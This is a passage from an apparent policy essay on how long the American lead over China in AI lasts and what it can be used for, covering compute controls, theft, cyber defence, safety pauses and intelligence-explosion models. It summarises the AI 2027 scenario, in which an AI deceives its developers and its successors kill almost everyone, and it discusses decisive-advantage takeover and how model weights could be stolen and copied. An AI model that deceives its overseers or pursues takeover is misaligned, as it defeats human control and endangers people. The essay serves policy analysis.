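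In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven DeepSeek papers with 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could establish, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had worked or studied in the United States. They were the most cited researchers in the group, and most are now in China. Of all the authors who had moved between countries, 70% ended up in China and 30% elsewhere.

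The Hoover figures describe where DeepSeek found its staff, not how many Chinese researchers leave the United States. They are compatible with Epoch AI's belief that the vast majority of those who go to American institutions stay there. Suppose that 100 Chinese researchers train in the United States and 85 stay. A company in China will recruit mainly from the other 15, so a study of its authors will find mostly the ones who returned.

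Pay helps explain why many stay. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI or Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. American companies can also hire people who know how Chinese laboratories work, and Epoch AI sees no reason to think such moves favour laboratories with little compute.

The 145 authors who never left China are the harder problem for a government that wants to withhold know-how. Stricter visas or hiring limits wouldn't have stopped them from learning their skills, and might have pushed some of the American-trained researchers to return home sooner.

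### Stolen code and stolen weights

Theft could close a gap faster than any other route. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 fills 2.8 terabytes, and a thief with access could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over six hours. The thief would then have the leader's exact model, including abilities that the leader's filters block for ordinary customers.

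The gain from stealing a model's weights would not last by itself, because weights don't show how to train the next model. The gap would begin to reopen with the leader's next release. A thief could slow this by using the stolen model to help train its own, with access to the probability the model gives every possible word as well as its finished text. Running many copies would still take many chips. Stolen training code would show how the model was trained, but the thief would have to adapt the code to different hardware and pay for the training.

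Companies have little incentive to publicise such thefts and may not detect them all. There is no reliable estimate of how much theft has contributed to Chinese progress, while the public record of distillation is much fuller. The risk from theft grows with the lead, because stealing a model that is further ahead would erase more months of the lead at once.

### Does the case of fighter jets apply to software?

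In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that advanced weapons have become so much more complex that imitating them no longer saves much time or money. Germany was able to build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but China has struggled to build jet fighters as good as American ones, even though it can study them with modern espionage. Their argument challenges the general assumption in theories of international relations that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy what others paid to invent.

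Complex technology is hard to copy because, as the Gillis explain in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, a tiny imperfection can make a whole system fail or leave an aircraft exposed to enemy countermeasures. Finding such flaws takes years of testing, and stolen blueprints don't contain the experience engineers gained from it.

The argument that imitation no longer saves time or money is weaker for software than for jets. A copied file is identical to the original, but the quality of a copied engine depends on the factory that makes it. A slightly worse training recipe will usually lower a model's score by only a few points, whereas a slightly wrong surface may make a stealth aircraft visible on radar. Testing is also faster, since DeepSeek could judge a training method in days. DeepSeek's R1 is a counterexample to the argument if Epoch AI is right that it needed about a tenth of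 o1's compute.

The argument fits AI chips much better. A chip factory depends on thousands of precise steps, and SMIC discards many of its advanced chips because of defects. Knowing how ASML's machines work hasn't enabled China to build its own. Large training clusters fall somewhere between models and chips, as DeepSeek's failed training run on Huawei's chips suggests. If imitation is easy for models and hard for chips, a government that wants to preserve a lead has good reason to concentrate on chips.

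### Britain's failed bans

Britain tried to keep its machines and skilled workers in the country during the Industrial Revolution. According to the textbook *A History of Western Society*, the law prohibited skilled mechanics from leaving until 1825 and banned exports of textile machinery until 1843. A 1785 law for Ireland set a £500 fine and a year in prison for anyone who lured textile workers abroad. Many workers left anyway, including William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter who built textile machines in Belgium.

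*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses government records to show that the bans became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. The mathematician Charles Babbage complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the bans also sacrificed the interests of domestic machine makers, much as chip controls now reduce Nvidia's sales.

Weak enforcement is one explanation for the failure. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post drawing on Jeremy's research, describes smugglers loading heavy machinery at major ports and buying insurance against getting caught. The United States today has far more power to enforce its rules, and many foreign companies obey them because they fear penalties.

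Britain's ban on exporting spinning machines did little once people who understood them had emigrated, because they could build new ones from wood and iron. Chips are harder to copy, since even an engineer who understands an Nvidia chip can't make one without an advanced factory. Britain's experience is therefore a strong warning against trying to contain AI know-how, but a weaker one against controls on chips.

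### Do chips still matter when ideas are free?

The delay formula for compute assumes that both sides get every software improvement at once. It is easy to add secrecy. Suppose that software multiplies effective compute by a factor a each year, and that the follower learns of each improvement d years late. The follower's delay is then

T = (ln R + d × ln a) / ln G

where R is the leader's advantage in compute and G is the yearly growth in effective compute. With R = 7, a = 10 and G = 50, the delay is six months if ideas spread instantly. If they take 2.5 months, it is about seven and a half. Each month of secrecy adds roughly 0.6 months to the lead.

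The free movement of ideas, like distillation, shortens the total lead but doesn't change the roughly three months that compute denial adds, because R and d enter the formula separately.

Historical data also suggest that chips matter most at the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected scores on one broad knowledge test for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each score came from training compute, from progress shared by the whole industry, and from methods particular to one company. Compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The compute behind the best models had grown almost 5,000-fold, while shared progress had made a given amount of compute only 7.5 times as effective.

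Below the frontier, by contrast, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, with shared and private methods about equally responsible. Ideas thus help a follower reach an old level of performance with less compute, but they have contributed less to reaching new levels. However, the study calculates compute from a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, so it may miss much of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Under this method, large gains made by o1 and R1 would be attributed to something other than compute.

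Some ideas also work better with more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for language models' efficiency gains up to 2023. Most of the changes they tested improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and combined they gave less than a tenfold gain. Two other changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, made up 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The benefit of both grew with the size of the training run.

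If every software gain grew with scale as steeply as the Transformer's did in these experiments, a sevenfold shortage of chips would have the effect of a 15-fold one, and the delay would rise from six months to perhaps seven or eight. This is an extreme case, since many improvements help small and large developers equally. The largest model in the experiments also had only 29 million parameters.

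A follower short of chips might still invent good methods of its own. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and examines how much compute developers used to create them. About half would have been possible with just eight H100s, and the paper concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. It projects that the median innovation will require around 1,000 H100s by 2028, still a tiny part of China's stock.

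Counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that methods that work without much compute can make training up to 3.5 times as efficient, but that the most powerful advances depend on scale. It predicts that export controls will slow progress without preventing it. A Chinese team may need only a few chips to discover an improvement, but an American company that reads the paper can benefit more by using it in a training run several times as large as the team's own.

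## What can be done with a lead of months, and what takes years?

A lead of a few months gives large companies time to fix much of their own software before rivals have equally capable models, and it could allow a short delay to make AI safer. Armed forces and economies take years to absorb a new technology, so for them a few months' lead in models matters less than which country puts models to use faster.

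### Cyber defence: finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find unknown flaws in software and combine several of them into a working attack without human help. A software company can use the same ability to find flaws in its own products before an attacker does. Anthropic therefore kept the model off the market in April 2026 and gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain essential software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

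Within about a month, these partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older Claude model. In April, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025.

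After someone finds a software flaw, someone else has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and check that nobody has already fixed it. The maintainers then write a patch, and users have to install it. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner. Attackers can study a patch to learn where the flaw was, so the risk grows for users who are slow to install it.

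One flaw can go through this process in three or four months, which is within the four-to-seven-month lag that UK AISI found for open-weight models in hacking. Tens of thousands of flaws at once are harder to handle in that time, especially in open-source software, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those rated serious and found that 91% were real flaws and 62% were serious.

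By late May, Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, though that presumably excludes the flaws still waiting. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. Customers of Anthropic's scanning tool used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, with a model weaker than Mythos Preview.

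The open-source backlog had grown by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list, which marks only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. The list probably misses many repairs, since VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in public records. But even 442 in seven months is only 63 a month, and at that pace it would take 50 years to get through the whole list. Many of the findings will turn out to be minor, duplicated or wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from a newer Anthropic scanning service.

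Anthropic's list doesn't cover the partners' own software, where most of the flaws were found. Partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to Anthropic figures in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That count doesn't show how many were fixed. Anthropic surveyed only some of the partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

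In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws in the early results had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Its advantage was clearer in building attacks, where it came first on two academic benchmarks. Anthropic concedes that public models can find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Some of Glasswing's benefit therefore came from getting large organisations to search their code, which did not require a lead.

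### How long did the head start last?

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months.

OpenAI, an American rival, needed only weeks to catch up. Its GPT-5.5, also released in April, made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. By July, four publicly available closed models had completed "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, in tests that UK AISI and CAISI describe.

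Developers of closed models can block hacking requests and ban users who make them. Defenders' head start lasts until attackers can use an equally capable model without such safeguards. Moonshot's Kimi K3 brought that moment closer, because anyone can now download it and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. But it was still far behind the leading American models at building attacks.

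The attacks of autumn 2026 are a first test of whether the head start helped. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that attackers exploited no new weaknesses and were combining network-testing software with cheap open models, or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers.

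Three weeks earlier, the agency had warned that AI was uncovering vulnerabilities at a rising rate, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The developers of Linux, which runs on most servers, had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in their kernel in a single month. The security company Brinqa found a similar pattern in the monthly patch releases it follows. Fixes rose from 167 in the first release after Glasswing began to 966 in September, while the number of flaws that attackers were already exploiting never exceeded two.

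Defenders may have fixed the new flaws before attackers found them, as Anthropic intended. Or attackers may not have needed new flaws, because so many organisations leave old ones unfixed. The NCSC's account of the attacks supports the second explanation, although both could be true. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, but attackers have only ever used a small share of published flaws, so this doesn't show which explanation is right.

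Newer models are already raising the standard defenders must meet. Britain's NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved UK AISI's hardest simulated attack, in which the testers had not planted any flaw. The agency advised organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to patch within hours. An organisation that takes weeks to patch benefits from a longer lead only if it uses the time to get faster at patching.

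The three months that compute denial probably adds to the American lead still have some value for defenders. Glasswing's partners verified about 32,000 flaws a month, so at that pace three more months would let them verify nearly 100,000 more before a comparable Chinese model appeared. The benefit would depend on how many they fixed, and the delay wouldn't stop attackers who buy illegally resold access to American models.

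### Safety: spending a lead on caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country can use part of its lead to make AI safe. He expects AI to take over AI research and to improve very quickly as a result. Developers would then be building systems much more capable than people without knowing whether they could control them. The leading country might need to pause development for, say, six months, or move much of its computing power from making models more capable to alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

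Aschenbrenner thinks a leader with a two-year lead could slow down, but one with a two-month lead would race ahead for fear of losing. He doesn't expect a treaty to prevent such a race. If a few months could decide which country dominates, each side would be tempted to restart its programme in secret. He thinks China would accept a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win.

If the leader pauses and the follower doesn't, the lead shrinks by the length of the pause. After a six-month pause, a country that was eight months ahead would still be two months ahead, but one that was five months ahead would be a month behind. If compute denial accounts for that three-month difference, it determines whether the country can pause and stay ahead. This is the strongest argument for adding a few months to a lead, but it depends on the pause lasting about six months, and nobody knows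 how long it would take to make an advanced AI system safe.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explores the same choice in a fictional scenario. A leading American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its newest AI is deceiving it. The best Chinese company is two months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to stop using the AI, and the scenario has a different ending for each decision.

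In one ending of the scenario AI 2027, the committee overseeing OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, votes 6–4 to keep using its most advanced AI, whose successors eventually kill almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain replaces the AI with a weaker one that reasons in plain English, so people can check its plans. The replacement makes research 20 times as fast, down from 70 times with the old AI. OpenBrain takes until January 2028 to build a trustworthy model about as capable as the one it had in October 2027, and by then its lead is gone.

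OpenBrain recovers because it has five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. In this story, an advantage in chips is more useful than a lead of months, because the company can give up its lead and use the chips to regain it. The story can't show that three months would be enough in reality, and its authors don't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

A larger lead doesn't guarantee that the leader will be careful. In the ending where OpenBrain carries on, its lead grows to three months, but its managers reply "Why stop when we are winning?" after China offers major concessions in return for a pause.

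### Why no American company can spend the national lead

The American lead over China belongs to a group of competing companies. Suppose the best of them is D months ahead of its nearest American competitor and N months ahead of the best Chinese company. The longest it can pause alone without losing first place is

longest pause = the smaller of D and N

Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of its closest American competitor and six months ahead of China. It can pause for one month before the competitor overtakes it. The United States is then still five months ahead of China, but no American company can use those five months for caution unless the others pause too.

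D has been small in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview within weeks, and in October Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored the same on the Artificial Analysis index. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave their fictional leader a larger lead, placing the other companies three to nine months behind it in late 2025.

Anthropic argues that close competition from China pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. American competitors create the same pressure, and denying chips to China does not relieve it. If companies fear each other more than they fear Chinese laboratories, a longer national lead may change their behaviour little.

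Governments could make the companies slow down together. In *AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five next-best American companies. They have to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, the leading company, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. This would probably be much harder in practice, because in the scenario the five companies' leaders agree to it and join the project. A law requiring every American developer to meet the same safety standards would be less drastic, because no company would fall behind the others by obeying it.

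A company can delay a release more easily than it can stop research. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 105 days before the company released a public model about as good. Staff could use Mythos Preview throughout that time, so Anthropic lost sales but kept its position in research. A lead of a few months is enough to delay a release this way. The delay reduces the risk that customers will misuse a model, but not the risk Aschenbrenner describes, which comes from developers using powerful AI to build still more powerful AI.

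### Military use: weeks or decades?

Anthropic argues that AI will change the military balance quickly, because a government can field a model's new abilities in targeting, hacking or coordinating drone swarms "in weeks, not years". The company points out that China's armed forces already buy DeepSeek's models for hacking and coordinating groups of unmanned vehicles.

The claim that a lead of months can be put to military use is most plausible for hacking. A small unit can run a new model on computers it already has and test it in secret, without changing how the rest of the armed forces work. Intelligence analysis is similar. But before armed forces can rely on an autonomous weapon in battle, they need sensors, radios and ammunition as well as the model, and soldiers who know when the weapon fails.

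Historical research suggests that armed forces usually take much longer. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to change a great deal. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies had overtaken it in carrier warfare by developing better ways to use the ships.

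Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe make a related argument in *Engines of Power* (2023). They compare AI to electricity, which affected armed forces over several decades through communications, manufacturing and many other routes. They expect AI to take a similar course and to favour countries with a broad civilian industry that can support it.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. By his figures, the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. Much of it had also been in service for years, including the F-117 stealth aircraft, which became operational in 1983.

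He thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive once AI is far more capable than people, because such AI could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year of lead would then be worth ten or more years of ordinary progress, though without that speedup a six-month lead is worth only six months. The argument depends on whether AI research speeds up dramatically and whether factories can keep pace.

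Even *AI 2027* treats factories as a bottleneck. Its AI systems design new robots very quickly, but people still have to buy and assemble the machinery that makes them. In February 2028 OpenBrain starts buying American car factories and converting them, and it expects robot production to reach a million a month by the middle of the year. The authors acknowledge that no industry has converted its assembly lines so fast.

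Slow adoption doesn't cancel a lead in models, but it makes the speed of adoption more important. Let L be the lead in months, and let A₁ and A₂ be the times the leader and the follower need to put a new model into service. The leader has the ability in service earlier by

lead in the field = L + A₂ − A₁

Suppose the lead in models, L, is six months. If both countries take three years to field the resulting ability, the leader's forces get it six months earlier. If the leader takes three years and the follower takes two, the follower's forces get it six months earlier. A difference in speed between the two military bureaucracies can easily cancel the three months that compute denial may add to the lead.

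A lead in AI gives an almost equally long lead in using new capabilities when they can be adopted within weeks, as may be the case in hacking. A few months are enough to break into a rival's networks or to repair one's own. For new weapons and tactics, a lead of a few months is useful mainly if a crisis occurs during those months.

### Economic strength: invention and adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computers, is the one that spreads it furthest. Many other accounts of economic power emphasise the country that first dominates a new industry and earns large profits from it. General-purpose technologies keep improving, have uses in many industries and become more valuable as people invent things to go with them. Their main economic benefits come from wide use,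 often decades after the invention. Ding thinks spreading them depends heavily on training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

Ding's historical cases fit the theory fairly well. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late 19th century, but the United States became the strongest economy by spreading machine tools and standardised production across its industries. Japan took the lead in important parts of electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, Ding argues, because American companies and universities spread the use of computers more widely. But three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and the countries differed in many other ways.

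Electricity shows why adoption can be slow. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the turn of the century and took about two more decades to supply half. Factory owners gained most once they replaced the central steam engine and its drive shafts with a separate motor for each machine, which often meant redesigning the building.

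Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan apply similar reasoning to AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see AI improving more on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. If they are right, a lead on benchmarks probably overstates a lead in economic usefulness, since most benchmarks rely on checkable answers.

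AI could still spread faster than electricity did. Companies can use a new model over the internet on the day of its release, without laying cables or rebuilding a factory. An AI that can do a whole job may also require less reorganisation than a tool that helps with part of one. If adoption becomes that easy, the number of copies a country can run will limit how widely it uses AI. Denying a rival compute will then matter more because it reduces the number of copies the rival can run than because it adds months to the lead.

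### China's adoption drive

Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that China's leaders aim to use AI throughout the economy rather than build a system that matches people at everything. Their "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, education, scientific research and government services.

Robots are a priority for China because it already makes many of the parts. The Chinese company Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and car makers such as Xiaomi and NIO are testing them on assembly lines. AI in the physical world is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. Chan also notes that developers download Chinese open models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

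These signs show effort and popularity, but not yet that China's economy gains more from AI. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. If that remains true, China would adopt AI more slowly, and the American lead in using AI would be longer than the American lead in models. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned $53 billion over three years.

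Compute denial both hurts and helps Chinese companies in this contest. It leaves them with fewer chips to serve customers, which slows adoption at home. But Chan attributes much of Chinese laboratories' work on efficient models to the same shortage, and these cheaper models spread more easily in other countries.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic argues for a lead of 12 to 24 months by comparing two possible futures. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, offshore rental and distillation, and its models are one to two years ahead by 2028. China can't match that year's breakthrough models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set international rules for AI. Other countries build their economies on American systems, which attracts more allies, customers and researchers and so extends the lead.

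In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing adopts AI faster than the United States does, in its armed forces and its economy. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheaper, slightly weaker systems around the world, and China gains influence over the countries that depend on them.

Anthropic would profit from the first scenario because it sells the American models it wants governments to promote. It also ranks model capability above adoption. Yet in its second scenario, China gains the advantage with worse models because it adopts them faster, which is close to Ding's theory. If differences in adoption can outweigh a lead of a few months, they might also outweigh a lead of a year. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be more useful than the present one, but still short compared with the decades electricity took to spread.

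A lead of months is short for setting rules. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal in April 2021 into a law in August 2024, and that involved only its own members. Aschenbrenner cites nuclear weapons as a precedent for a leader that imposed rules on the rest of the world. But the United States lost its nuclear monopoly after four years, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature only in 1968, 19 years after the first Soviet test. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty, at a time when neither leading power could keep the technology from the other.

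The table compares these uses with the present gap, which most estimates put at roughly three to eight months.

| Use of the lead | Time it needs | Is the present gap enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies repairing their own software | Weeks to months | Mostly, if they patch quickly |
| Repairing open-source software and reaching slow users | Years at the present pace | No |
| Delaying a release for safety tests | Weeks to months | Yes |
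| Pausing development to make AI safer | Unknown; Aschenbrenner's example is six months | Only near the top of the range, and only if American companies pause together |
| Military hacking and intelligence analysis | Weeks to months | Probably |
| New weapons and tactics | Years to decades | No, unless AI greatly speeds up research and production |
| Economic strength | Years to decades | No; the speed of adoption and the number of chips matter more |
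| International rules | Three years or more | No |

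## Does a lead widen when AI does the AI research?

If AI speeds up AI research equally on both sides, the leader pulls further ahead in capability, but the follower still reaches each level the same number of months later. The gap in months widens only if the leader's research speeds up more than the follower's. That could happen if the follower is short of chips, because AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to carry out experiments.

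Some supporters of compute denial hope for a lead of much more than a few months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). Whether that happens depends on how AI research speeds up and who benefits.

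### From 30 years to four months

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made an early case that a lead of months could be decisive. He accepted a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. But he did not accept the common inference that no single AI project could dominate because progress would be gradual and many rivals would share in it.

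Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No great power ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, but Kokotajlo thought one that did could have taken over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead that large a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo admitted that he is not a historian, and his claim is hard to test because nobody has had such a lead.

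If progress becomes 10 times as fast, three years contain 30 years' worth of it. If it becomes 100 times as fast, 0.3 years do. The lead a country needs is therefore

decisive lead = 30 years / speed-up

At the fast end this is less than four months, only slightly more than the three months that compute denial probably adds.

Kokotajlo also thought that a project could keep such a lead. In his model, each project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish or hoard them. It can use its own hoard and everything that others have published, so the project with the largest hoard is ahead even if the rest of the world discovers more in total. He expected research to speed up far more than leaks and spying would, because people would still run the companies. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo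 thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate.

### Ninety ideas, a year or five weeks

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Hoarding increases the number of ideas that only the leader has, but the time a follower needs to catch up also depends on how quickly it finds ideas of its own:

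lead in time = lead in ideas / ideas the follower finds per year

Suppose the leader has 90 more secret ideas than its rival. If the rival finds 90 ideas a year, it is a year behind. If AI then makes research ten times as fast, the rival finds 900 a year, and the same 90-idea gap puts it only about five weeks behind.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that share none of their research to identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car passes every point three seconds after the first. Public research is like a strong wind behind both cars. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks sharply in seconds.

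The correction matters because the lead needed for domination shrinks as research speeds up. If the leader's hoard stays the same size, its lead shrinks in proportion, so it gets no closer to domination. At ten times the speed, a one-year lead becomes five weeks and the 30 years needed become three, so the leader still has a thirtieth of what it needs. But if the lead in months holds steady, acceleration helps. By Kokotajlo's rule, an eight-month lead becomes decisive once progress is 45 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, and a five-month lead once it is 72 times as fast. The three extra months would therefore make the lead decisive sooner, if progress ever became that fast.

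Kokotajlo withdrew the original argument but not the whole conclusion. He still thought a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably dominate. A reader suggested that leaks and spying depend on social processes that may not speed up as much as technology, which would make hoarding easier. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

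The estimate that compute denial adds three months to a lead assumes the present pace of progress. If AI doubled that pace on both sides and the ratio of their chips stayed the same, the three months would likewise shrink to one and a half, though the difference in capability would be the same.

### Two countries on the same accelerating curve

A second example shows how a lead can widen in capability while staying the same in time. Suppose that the leader's capability at time t, in months, is

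capability = 1 / (T − t)

This curve gets steeper and steeper and becomes infinite at time T. The follower moves along the same curve six months later, so its capability is 1 / (T + 6 − t). If the leader has s months to go before T, then

leader's capability / follower's capability = (s + 6) / s = 1 + 6/s

The table also gives the ratios for the leads the United States might have without compute denial (five months) and with it (eight months).

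| Months before the leader's T | Ratio with a 5-month gap | Ratio with a 6-month gap | Ratio with an 8-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 1.42 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 3 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Three extra months of lead barely change the ratio two years before T, but they raise it from six to nine one month before T. Under exponential growth, where capability rises by the same percentage every month, a given lead would produce the same ratio at any date. The value of an added lead therefore depends heavily on whether progress keeps accelerating.

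The model breaks down near T, because nothing real becomes infinite. A shortage of chips, electricity or new discoveries would flatten the curve at some point, and the largest ratios in the table come from the part of the curve near T, where this is most likely. Nobody knows when T would come or whether it exists, so a government could not tell which row of the table applied to it.

The model also assumes that the follower copies nothing and does research as efficiently as the leader. Copying would shorten the gap, while a shortage of chips would lengthen it. A project that is seven times as capable by this abstract measure doesn't necessarily have seven times the influence outside the laboratory, where factories and armies change more slowly.

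### What would lengthen the gap in months

A small, lasting difference in research speed can have a large effect on an accelerating curve. Suppose the leader is 24 months from T and the follower is six months behind, but the follower's research goes only 80% as fast at any given level of capability. The follower would need 30 months to reach the top of the curve at full speed, but at 80% it needs 30 / 0.8 = 37.5 months, so it arrives 13.5 months after the leader instead of six.

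More compute for experiments could produce such a difference. A laboratory with more chips can test more ideas at once and check more of them at realistic scale. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and denying China compute helps keep that ratio high. In that case, the controls could do more than add a fixed number of months to the lead, because the follower would lose more time at every step.

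Secrecy also helps the leader, since a follower that can't use the leader's discoveries has to make its own. However, the main ideas have usually reached rivals within months. Kokotajlo also notes that a project that doesn't sell its innovations forgoes revenue and may lose to rivals that do. He thought investors would tolerate this for a few years, as they have often funded unprofitable AI companies. A project that people know to be ahead also attracts talent and investment more easily.

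A laboratory can keep its best model in-house and use it for research before rivals have anything comparable. Suppose a private model doubles research speed for 105 days, which is how long the public had to wait for an equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The leader does 210 days of work, measured at the old pace, while its rival does 105. Once the rival has an equally good model, it also works at double speed and makes up the 105-day difference in about 53 days.

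A single private model would thus gain the leader less than two months, but the leader may have a better one by the time its rival catches up. OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher roughly quadrupled between July and late August 2026. Willison (2026) guesses that employees had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, laboratories already use their unreleased models heavily in research.

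### When would AI research feed on itself?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI, so that progress keeps getting faster. A software-driven explosion would need no additional chips or people. Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would produce still better software.

Suppose AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

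If r is 1, doubling research doubles the number of AI researchers, but the next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes just as long. If r is 2, the number of researchers quadruples while the work only doubles, so the next doubling takes half the time. An explosion therefore requires r greater than 1.

The size of r also matters. If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 2, the next three take six months, three months and six weeks. The total amount of research then follows the curve 1 / (T − t), where T is two years, and in theory becomes infinite at that point. If r is 1.2, the next three doublings take about ten, nine and eight months, and the total becomes infinite after almost eight years. If r is 0.8, they take about 14, 16 and 18 months, and progress slows down.

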